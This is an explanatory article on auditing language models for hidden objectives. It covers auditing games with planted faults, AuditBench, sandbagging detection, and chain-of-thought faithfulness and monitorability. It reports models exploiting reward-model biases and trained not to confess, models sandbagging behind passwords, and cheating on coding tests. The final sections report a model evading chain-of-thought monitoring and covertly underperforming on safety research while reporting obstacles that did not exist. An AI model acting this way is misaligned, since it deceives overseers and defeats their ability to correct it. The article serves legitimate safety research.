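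In another experiment, the model had to continue text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of how many characters each line contains. It broke the lines in about the right places, yet the lens showed no numbers in the J-space until the researchers asked how long a line was. The model then answered correctly. When the researchers removed the main J-space directions, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost completely at questions with an unstated intermediate step.

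Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model may need the J-space to combine information in new ways, but can do without it for well-practised tasks. They don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch misconduct, because a habit that training has reinforced often enough might bypass the J-space. The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of readout to longer phrases by deriving a direction from each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation, which helps with concepts that people have words for.

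Words related to a hidden objective can appear in the lens's output even when the conversation has nothing to do with that objective. In the model trained to exploit reward models, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 tokens at the start of answers, even when the prompt was a multiplication problem. The logit lens showed neither word, and neither appeared in a version of the model without the objective. But the model with the objective had learned it from English documents that described it explicitly.

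The review assistant learned from raters' scores to go easy on veterans, and nobody ever described the pattern to it. Its leniency might work like the line breaks, guiding each sentence without any word for it entering the J-space. Asking the assistant about its reviews could bring information about the leniency into the J-space, as asking about line length did, but only if the assistant already keeps track of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar concern that a model with a backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words even when other methods can detect it. If the assistant can't put its leniency into words either, the auditor could read every explanation without finding it.

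## Audits of models with a known hidden behaviour

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model can't tell whether the model is sound or her tools missed a fault. Researchers can learn how often auditors miss faults by planting some. They train a model to misbehave in a specific way, give it to auditors who don't know what that way is, and check the auditors' report against the truth. They call this exercise an "auditing game" and the model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

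### Why researchers plant the fault

An auditor's hit rate is the number of faults she finds divided by the number the model has. Every audit gives the first number. But an audit that finds six faults in a commercial model has a hit rate of 100% if the model has six and 10% if it has 60, and the auditor's report would be the same in both cases.

An auditor could estimate the total number of faults in a model from the overlap between two independent audits, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one team finds ten faults, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists, then the second team caught 40% of the first team's faults. If it also caught 40% of all the faults, there are 20. But this assumes that a fault one team missed is no harder than average for the other team to find. A disposition that only a rare cue sets off is hard for any team to find, so both teams tend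 to miss it and the estimate comes out too low. User reports don't solve this, because users notice only some of what the auditors missed.

Researchers who plant faults in models know how many they planted, so they can calculate the fraction that auditors find. That fraction covers only the faults the researchers thought to plant. They can measure false alarms only if some of the models have no planted fault.

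### The model that flattered its grader

The model in Anthropic's 2025 game had practised exploiting 47 of the 52 supposed biases of reward models. The researchers wanted auditors to look for an objective, so they had to show that the model had one and not just 47 separate habits. The model also exploited the five biases it had never practised on, and new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. These behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly, so Anthropic concludes that the model was aiming for whatever it believed would score highly.

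At first the model readily admitted this. The researchers then trained it never to do so, partly by teaching it that reward models give low scores to such admissions.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. After some open-ended work, Anthropic told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and for everything else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to trace the behaviour to systematic errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviours. Learning one behaviour was a substantial hint. An auditor of the assistant that goes easy on veterans' business plans would have a much easier job if someone gave her one flattering review and told her it was a symptom.

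The teams had different levels of access to the model and its data. The three that succeeded had a representative sample of the training data, and the fourth had none.

The auditors tried many approaches, including chatting with the model and noting oddities such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also prefilled its answers, meaning they wrote the opening words for it. When the opening looked like a private note, the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. The breakthrough came from finding the small set of training documents that described the biases. A team that had found them could read the list of biases in them or ask the model for everything it had learned about the subject.

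The best team found these documents with 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active, and found one that was most active on documents about reward-model biases. The researchers were astonished because they seemed to have extracted hidden knowledge from the model. They then searched the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence and found the documents just as well, so they had not needed the model's internals.

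The model's internal features were more useful to an auditor who started from a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching for text similar to that recipe turns up only recipes, but some of the features active while the model writes it represent reward-model biases, and those features lead to the right documents.

The scores alone are weak evidence of how much the training data mattered. If the data had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without data. How the other teams succeeded is better evidence, since they relied on documents in that data. This also makes the result harder to apply elsewhere, and Anthropic cautions that real models may not come with a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with them. The nearest equivalent for the review assistant is thousands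 of raters' scores, in which a low score for one harsh reply to a veteran looks like a matter of taste.

### Repeating the game

AI agents can play an auditing game repeatedly, whereas human auditors can play it only once because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent tools for chatting with the model, analysing data and examining the model's internals. Under realistic conditions, the agent solved Anthropic's game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

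In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on the openly available Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could study it. They used the same documents about reward models, then trained the model on pairs of answers, favouring the answer that exploited more biases. The model also exploited biases that those pairs didn't cover. Finally, they trained it to resist interrogation, after which it almost never revealed its objective, even when the AI interrogating it already had that information.

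That last stage blocked two techniques that had occasionally worked on Anthropic's model. One makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it may disclose more. The other has it complete a third-person description of "the assistant". They had revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, respectively, but both rates were close to zero on the new one. A technique's success therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the model was trained against disclosure.

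A sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary version of Llama nevertheless had a feature that was active when the model with the hidden behaviour exploited various biases, for example by quoting a country's population or recommending a film for no reason. The feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether an auditor would have recognised the feature's significance.

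### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One model with one objective can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery or steering the user towards an emotional bond, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or opposing AI regulation when specific legislation comes up.

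The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trained the model to imitate answers from which the confession had been removed. The stronger method also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confession produced 56 models.

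In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues published figures for how often the models confessed when questioned with prompts they hadn't seen in training.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Confessions before training against them | After the stronger training |
|---|---|---|
| From demonstrations | about 9% | about 1% |
| From documents | about 51% | about 2% |

The difference in the middle column makes sense because the documents, unlike the demonstrations, had described the behaviour. The researchers were surprised that models in the demonstration group confessed at all. The percentages are shares of prompts. A model that confesses 1% of the time has a 63% chance of confessing at least once in 100 independent attempts, but the auditor must then recognise the true confession. That is difficult because models also confess to faults they don't have, and they often did so when the researchers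 steered their activations towards honesty.

The auditor in these experiments was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts at each model in each configuration, or 11,648 attempts overall. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if a language model judged that at least one guess was right.

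This rule is generous, because an agent that always included flattery, self-promotion and deference to users among its ten guesses would be right about 3 of the 14 behaviours (21%) without ever speaking to the model. A developer who received ten suspected faults from an auditor would also have to work out which to believe. Some guesses that didn't match the hidden behaviour might also be real faults, since the researchers hadn't removed the quirks Llama already had.

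### What each tool added

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turns, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| One of the same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

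Each configuration covers 896 attempts. The March release gave about 37% for chat alone. The researchers later found a bug in the data for the stronger anti-confession training, which had taught some models to add an invented user reply to their answers. They retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The table shows the corrected results.

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Raw text completion gives the model text to continue without chat formatting, so it is less likely to answer in its assistant role. In the batch version, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives the results together. On models that had learned from documents, the batch version succeeded in 86.6% of attempts with the milder anti-confession training and 82.6% with the stronger. Those figures imply an average of only about 31% on the models that had learned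 from demonstrations. Much of the tool's success seems to come from models that had recently been trained on thousands of documents about themselves and could be made to continue similar text.

White-box tools gave mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder anti-confession training, the success rate averaged 46.9% with the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same milder training. On models with the stronger anti-confession training, they lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points.

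Activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, were among the best of the five. Their most striking success was in identifying opposition to AI regulation. In the March figures, an agent with an oracle identified this behaviour in 88% of attempts, while an agent with chat alone never did. The corrected figures are 14 of 16 attempts with an oracle and 1 of 16 with chat alone. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it comes from one behaviour in one of the four training conditions. Two of the batch tools also found this behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts without looking inside the model.

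How the researchers had trained a model often mattered more than which tool the agents used. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder anti-confession training. They succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

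One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles the review assistant's softness towards veterans. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An agent that could only chat with the model rarely discovered this, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent also had batches of user turns written by the model, it discovered the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts on a demonstration model and 15 of 16 on a document model. In those turns the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users.

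The review assistant probably invented veterans because half of its extra training consisted of conversations built around the planted favouritism. If only one in 200 of its training conversations had mentioned military service, it would have had little reason to invent them. A tool that found the planted favouritism almost every time could easily miss the same kind of favouritism in a model that had picked it up from ordinary ratings.

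### When the investigator misses the evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent, by giving each tool's output to a language model that knew the planted behaviour and asking whether the output pointed to that behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons for it.

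Agents don't use good tools enough. In two thirds of the attempts where an agent could use raw text completion one prompt at a time, it never did. Agents with this tool succeeded only about 15% of the time at finding behaviours that the batch version reliably exposes. Agents given prefilling often started the model's answer with words the model would probably have chosen anyway, which reveals nothing.

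A noisy tool can also draw an agent away from a method that was working. Petri holds probing conversations with a model and summarises the most worrying ones, but its standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. They identified deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with chat alone, but identified a model's concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

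An agent may have good evidence and still not think of the right explanation. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the listed tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which is a strong clue to anyone who already knows the answer, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents called it sycophancy.

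Batch tools help with underuse because they do the repeated prompting for the agent, but the agent still has to come up with the right hypothesis. The researchers think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5, the investigator, was a fairly modest model. Until the gap narrows, a test in which the judge already knows the answer will overstate how much a tool helps an auditor who has to find it.

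### A game with innocent models

Human auditors can also disregard a tool that is right. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which this happened. A model is sandbagging when it hides how capable it is during tests. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to say which were sandbagging. Unlike Anthropic's game and AuditBench, this one included models without a hidden behaviour, which made it possible to count false alarms too.

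Two of the five models were designed to underperform on some tests. Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, imitated an 8-billion-parameter model on most tests unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Of the three controls, two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. The third was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that did nothing.

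The auditors spent 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three innocent models and said that only Cedar, which had a hidden behaviour, was fit to deploy. They were 95% confident that the padded copy was sandbagging, although they had the original as a trusted reference throughout. They had expected a more capable model, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. The scoring rules rewarded high confidence, so the auditors may have exaggerated theirs. In a second phase, they had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They then identified Cedar and cleared one of the innocent models, but became less suspicious of Oak, which they had classified correctly in the first phase. They ended with two of the five correct.

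Across the game and the analysis after it, the researchers tried ten methods.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading test transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar; flagged innocent models |
| Prompts meant to raise scores | Often helped innocent models as much |
| Making the model write the user's turns | Guilty models incriminated themselves no more than innocent ones |
| Probes for deception | Correct on Cedar; double negatives caused false alarms |
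| Probes for sandbagging (after the game) | About as useful as the deception probes |
| Adding noise to the model (after the game) | Ambiguous |
| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Some suspicious features; false alarms still possible |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored both guilty models; sometimes improved innocent ones |
| Training on an answer from a different test | Worked on Cedar but not on selective sandbagging |
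| Training the model not to refuse | No effect on the guilty models |

During the first phase, the deception probe gave consistently high readings for Cedar on many tests. The auditors didn't trust these readings, because they couldn't be sure what the probe had learned to detect, and it also reacted to double negatives in other models. They relied instead on transcripts and prompting, which misled them.

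Training on a single worked answer was the most successful method. If a model's score jumps after one example, it probably had the ability already. Cedar's scores rose by roughly as much as it had been hiding. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges. A later test raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the jump overstated how much Oak had been hiding. One model that was hiding nothing also gained 10 points on a science test, which kept the auditors suspicious of it.

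The method is therefore more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that a developer could use it to remove underperformance without confirming that it existed. The institute still wants better detection, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. With so few models and one team of auditors, Taylor and colleagues don't give detection rates for any of the ten methods. In a trial game with simpler models, the same auditors identified one of two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged none of the others, so the difficulty of detection depends heavily on who prepares the models.

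### From planted faults to natural ones

The most obvious doubt about these games is that planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through each one and the model it came from, recorded the activations at the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. The averages contained clear traces of the planted training, even though the web text was unrelated to it. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers added its average difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cake baking.

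An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good as agents that could only prompt the model at identifying the general aim of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces appear because all the training examples share one theme. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces, though sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. A commercial model's training covers thousands of subjects, so a disposition acquired there may leave no such trace.

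Researchers also usually plant faults in a finished model, whereas a disposition that forms during ordinary training may be followed by a great deal more training. Auditors in an auditing game know that there is probably something to find, which affects how long they look and how they interpret what they see. For example, the auditors at the AI Security Institute expected sandbagging and thought they saw it in a harmless copy of their own reference model.

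Other features of the games make them harder than real audits. Most model organisms have been trained to hide their behaviour, whereas nobody trained the review assistant to hide its softness towards veterans. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than one that began sandbagging by accident, partly because it doesn't need to reason about the decision in writing. A model that did reason about it might reveal the sandbagging, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods.

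The planted behaviour may also be weaker than its creators intended, in which case auditors are blamed for missing something the model barely does. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model than the one in the main experiments. They used preregistered criteria to filter the models by how clearly each showed its behaviour, then tested seven.

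Some of these differences raise the hit rate and others lower it, so discounting the rate from an auditing game doesn't give the rate for real models. A tool that fails to find a narrow, recent fault the auditor already suspects is unlikely to find a diffuse one, unless it failed because the model was trained to conceal the fault. A tool's success in a game is weaker evidence of how it would do on real models, because it may depend on traces that are left only when a fault is planted deliberately.

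Defenders of the games reply that no other setting gives researchers a known answer to check results against. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this as a reason for working with planted faults, since researchers often don't know the truth about misalignment that arises naturally and can't easily control what else varies. The reply is correct and justifies running the games, but it doesn't make planted faults any more like natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that researchers should test tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which kind a real model will resemble.

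Kane and colleagues tried to test a method on natural faults as well. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small random share of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the tendency should learn to show it openly with fewer weights. They score this as

*R* = *e*(*p*) / *e*(1)

where *e*(*p*) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a fraction *p* of the weights, and *e*(1) is how strongly it shows it after training all of them. With too small a fraction no model learns anything, and with too large a fraction every model does, so the method depends on a range in between. In that range it distinguished all seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviours and didn't match them exactly.

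One of the two natural cases was Gemma3-27b-it, an open model that expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Training 15% to 25% of the adjustable weights brought out about as much distress as training all of them. This was not true of two other models that lack the tendency.

The other case was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the weights trained, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour. *R* was zero for two behaviours the model wasn't known to have, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. An auditor wouldn't need to know which prompts trigger the false claims, but she would need to suspect the behaviour to write the examples. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

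The answer key for the Qwen model came from an earlier audit, in which another team ran a large automated search for prompts that make the model misbehave. The search found prompts that produce false claims about running code, but none that produce anger or drug recommendations. Nobody knows what share of the model's real misbehaviours it found. If the new method had detected a real tendency to anger that the search had missed, the detection would have looked like a false alarm.

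## What models write and say about their own reasoning

If Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claims to have run some code, an auditor can find out by checking the log of its actions, but she has no such log for checking a model's account of its reasons. Models give these accounts freely, both in the chain of thought they write before an answer and in reply to questions, and anyone can read them without special tools. How far an auditor can trust them depends partly on whether the model needs to write them to complete its task.

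### Text as working memory

A model can take only a limited number of dependent reasoning steps without writing anything down. At a later token it can use intermediate results from earlier ones, but only in layers above those that produced them. A series of steps that each depend on the last therefore can't use more layers than the model has. If a model has 100 layers and each step takes ten, it can take ten steps in a row. To take an eleventh, it has to write something down. The written token goes back in at the first layer, which gives the model another 100 layers to work with.

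*Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues from this limit that a model has to use text as working memory when a task is hard enough. If the task is complicated misconduct, such as a break-in planned over many steps, at least part of the plan has to appear in text that an overseer can read. On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write its intentions down, though it may still do so out of habit.

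The paper, by roughly forty researchers, also calls the opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers could let the writing drift away from language people can follow. Developers could reward reasoning that looks good, which would teach models to produce it. New designs could carry long calculations forward as activations instead of text. The paper recommends that developers build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Live Science's *AI could soon think in ways we don't even understand* quotes a further concession that even on hard tasks, a model might write only harmless-looking reasoning and hide the incriminating part.

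The working-memory argument is strong for elaborate schemes but weak for simple ones. The hypothetical assistant that goes easy on veterans' business plans has to reason about a plan to assess it, and its chain of thought may well show that reasoning. But it can leave the worst criticism out of the review without any further reasoning, so it doesn't need to write about the omission.

### Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

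A model's stated reasoning is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable to the degree that a reader can use it to detect what she is looking for. The two properties often occur together, but reasoning can have either one without the other.

Suppose the review assistant writes, "This user served in the army, and veterans run disciplined businesses, so I'll be encouraging." If it is really encouraging because raters once marked down harsh replies to veterans, its stated reasoning is unfaithful. A monitor would still catch the favouritism, because the text connects military service with a kinder review. If an assistant that checks software for security flaws writes out exactly the analysis it relied on, its reasoning is faithful. But if that analysis contains a subtle mistake, a monitor that doesn't understand the code can't use the reasoning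 to find it.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, 200 pieces of code to check for vulnerabilities. They used a probe to find a direction in the model's activations associated with the step of identifying a vulnerability. When they removed that direction, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases when they removed random directions. This is borderline evidence that the step the model wrote about also affected its answer.

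A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but gave the right grade only 42% of the time. It would have scored 53% by calling every analysis correct. It recognised 4 of 34 incorrect analyses from DeepSeek-14B and two larger models. In one that it missed, the model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. All three jurors accepted this, although two human reviewers pointed out that the functions involved all stop at the first null character. People given the same materials agreed with one another moderately well, so the materials did contain information that a capable reader could use.

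In their other case, a monitor correctly distinguished answers that a hint had changed from answers that it hadn't, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success is no evidence that the reasoning text was useful, let alone faithful.

Li and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about oversight to state which links between the computation, the text and the monitor's verdict they tested, which they assumed, and which text the monitor read. A developer may replace the raw reasoning with a summary, which can drop the hesitation, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor would need to judge how confident the model was.

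### Leaving out the hint

The best-known measurement of faithfulness comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, while others looked improper, such as an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

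Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's chains of thought averaged about 2,060 tokens when they omitted the hint and about 1,440 when they included it, so the omissions weren't for brevity. In a further experiment, a model was rewarded during training for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the training settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

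These percentages are shares of the cases in which a hint changed the answer. A rate of 25% is poor for someone who wants to block a bad action before it happens, because they get only one chance. But an auditor who only wants to know whether a model uses such hints can read many transcripts. If each use had an independent 25% chance of being mentioned, she would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one mention in ten uses. At 2%, the chance would be 18%. Real cases aren't independent, because a model may readily mention one kind of hint and never mention another.

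A more basic objection is that a model can copy a hinted answer in a single step without needing to write about the hint, so the experiment tests a case where nobody expected the text to be revealing. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning the model needs to compute it. The paper argues that only the second kind matters for catching serious harm, and that models have great difficulty hiding it. When METR repeated the hint experiment with hints that took substantial reasoning to decipher, the models almost always wrote that reasoning out.

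This objection is a convincing defence of the chain of thought as evidence of difficult misconduct, but it helps much less with an audit of values. Flattery, favouritism and a slight bias on political questions are all easy to carry out, so they are more like the hint a model can copy than the hint it has to decipher.

### How well monitors do

In December 2025 OpenAI published three types of evaluation that measure monitorability directly, by giving a second model (the monitor) the evidence and asking it what the first model did. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the first model's situation that changes its behaviour, and the monitor has to detect the influence. In a process test, the monitor has to judge whether the model used a particular method to reach its answer. In an outcome-property test, it has to judge whether the result has some property, for example whether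 the code only appears to solve the problem.

The score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it lets through. A monitor that catches 90% of true cases and lets through 90% of innocent ones scores 0.81. A monitor that flags nothing or flags everything scores zero, so developers can't improve the score just by making the monitor more suspicious.

In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only the actions and final outputs. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Most of the models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and the amount of reinforcement learning made little difference at the scale used at the time.

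Longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor, so developers can improve monitorability by choosing a smaller model that reasons for longer over a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can sometimes match the larger one's performance. But as Inc. Russia points out, the longer reasoning takes more computing power and time, so a company that handles millions of requests has a financial reason to choose the larger model.

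Like a probe's scores, these cover only properties that someone has already thought of. An auditor who hadn't thought of veterans would have to notice a pattern across chains of thought that each look reasonable on their own.

### Whether a model can rewrite its reasoning

A monitor that catches today's models might fail if a model could control what its reasoning looked like. Researchers call this ability controllability and measure it by giving a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords, change the writing style or insert a particular phrase.

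In March 2026 OpenAI and several universities published results for 13 models from four developers on more than 13,000 such tasks. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that the models altered between 0.1% and 15.4% of their chains of thought as instructed. OpenAI called these low rates good news, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning probably can't disguise a plan either. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell quickly with longer reasoning and with more training after the initial stage.

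The reassuring result from March lasted about six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Control depends on length, so the 60.9% isn't directly comparable with the 15.4% from March. These three figures use the same range of lengths, though, and the increase between them is far too large to be an artefact of the test.

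A model's ability to control its written reasoning is only an indirect sign of danger. A model told not to write "veteran" might write "former soldier" instead, and a monitor could still follow the reasoning. Following a user's instruction about style also differs from deciding to mislead a monitor. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's later work found that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

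OpenAI separately tested whether Astra would evade monitoring of its chain of thought. When researchers told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote a much shorter one. At the highest reasoning settings, some of its successful simulated attacks contained only actions and no reasoning. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it became even harder to monitor. That test measures ability because Astra was told to evade, and OpenAI said the results don't mean that Astra routinely deceives users. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitoring raised about half as many serious misalignment flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

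That comparison would be more reassuring if both models were equally easy to monitor. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older and a newer model each misbehave 100 times, and that monitors catch 80 of the older model's cases and 40 of the newer one's. The number of flags would halve even though behaviour hadn't improved. Nobody has shown that this happened with Astra, which could really be better behaved. A count of flags can't settle the question without an estimate of how many cases the monitors miss.

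The trend has continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the next system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. thezvi thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but expects that monitoring the reasoning alone will soon be of little use in the cases that matter most.

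### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model that can do a task without writing out its reasoning has no need to disguise that reasoning. The length of the problems a model can solve this way is therefore a second measure of how fragile monitoring is. In one respect it is more worrying than the first, because a short, honest chain of thought can leave out most of the reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* forecast this kind of erosion in May 2026. It drew on 25 interviews with experts and described how each means of oversight, including the chain of thought, could degrade. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models and published the results on 2 December, in a study by Taylor and colleagues. The institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), explains that the results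 matter because developers can't yet guarantee that agents behave as intended, so they depend on monitors to stop an agent before it does harm and on records to reconstruct what happened afterwards.

Without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve problems that take a student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models could solve only those that take about 6. Anthropic has reported a similar finding for Claude Mythos 5.2, so the change has appeared at more than one company.

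Minutes of student time are a convenient unit, but they are hard to apply to misconduct. A problem that takes a person 40 minutes may need a long series of dependent steps, or just a few steps and a lot of knowledge that the student has to look up. Only the first kind tests the limit on working memory, so the figure doesn't mean that Astra could silently plan 40 minutes' worth of sabotage. Still, auditors can no longer assume that a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning just because a person would need scratch paper.

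Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, accounts for some of this. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) describes OpenAI's study of what drives the two measures. One factor is perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Models with lower perplexity reasoned better without a chain of thought. This is a problem for oversight because the main purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity.

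Some changes in architecture had the same effect. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take without writing them down, so a design that sends activations through the same layers several times before producing a token allows more unwritten steps. OpenAI uses a design of this kind, called recurrent depth, in Astra. When it released the model, OpenAI attributed the loss of monitorability to greater capability, and said that neither the architecture nor any direct pressure on the chain of thought had caused it. The November study doesn't contradict that claim about Astra, but it shows that architecture, which developers choose, can affect monitorability.

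Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. In March, OpenAI had found that controllability fell with training after the initial stage, so developers could hope that ordinary progress would keep reasoning honest. The newer result removes that hope for at least some kinds of training. Pachocki calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

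OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed the 2025 paper that called monitorability an opportunity, as did Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. TNW (2026) reports that by September 2026 the two were on opposite sides of a public dispute about Astra, in which Pachocki wrote that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". His worry is reasonable because legible reasoning costs money, and a company has less reason to keep paying for it if it believes its rivals have stopped. Critics can answer that companies will find it easier to drop legible reasoning quietly if nobody reports its decline.

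In one case, Astra's reasoning left out what an auditor would want to know. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the model was doing poor safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that its monitors didn't flag the behaviour and that in most of these sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform.

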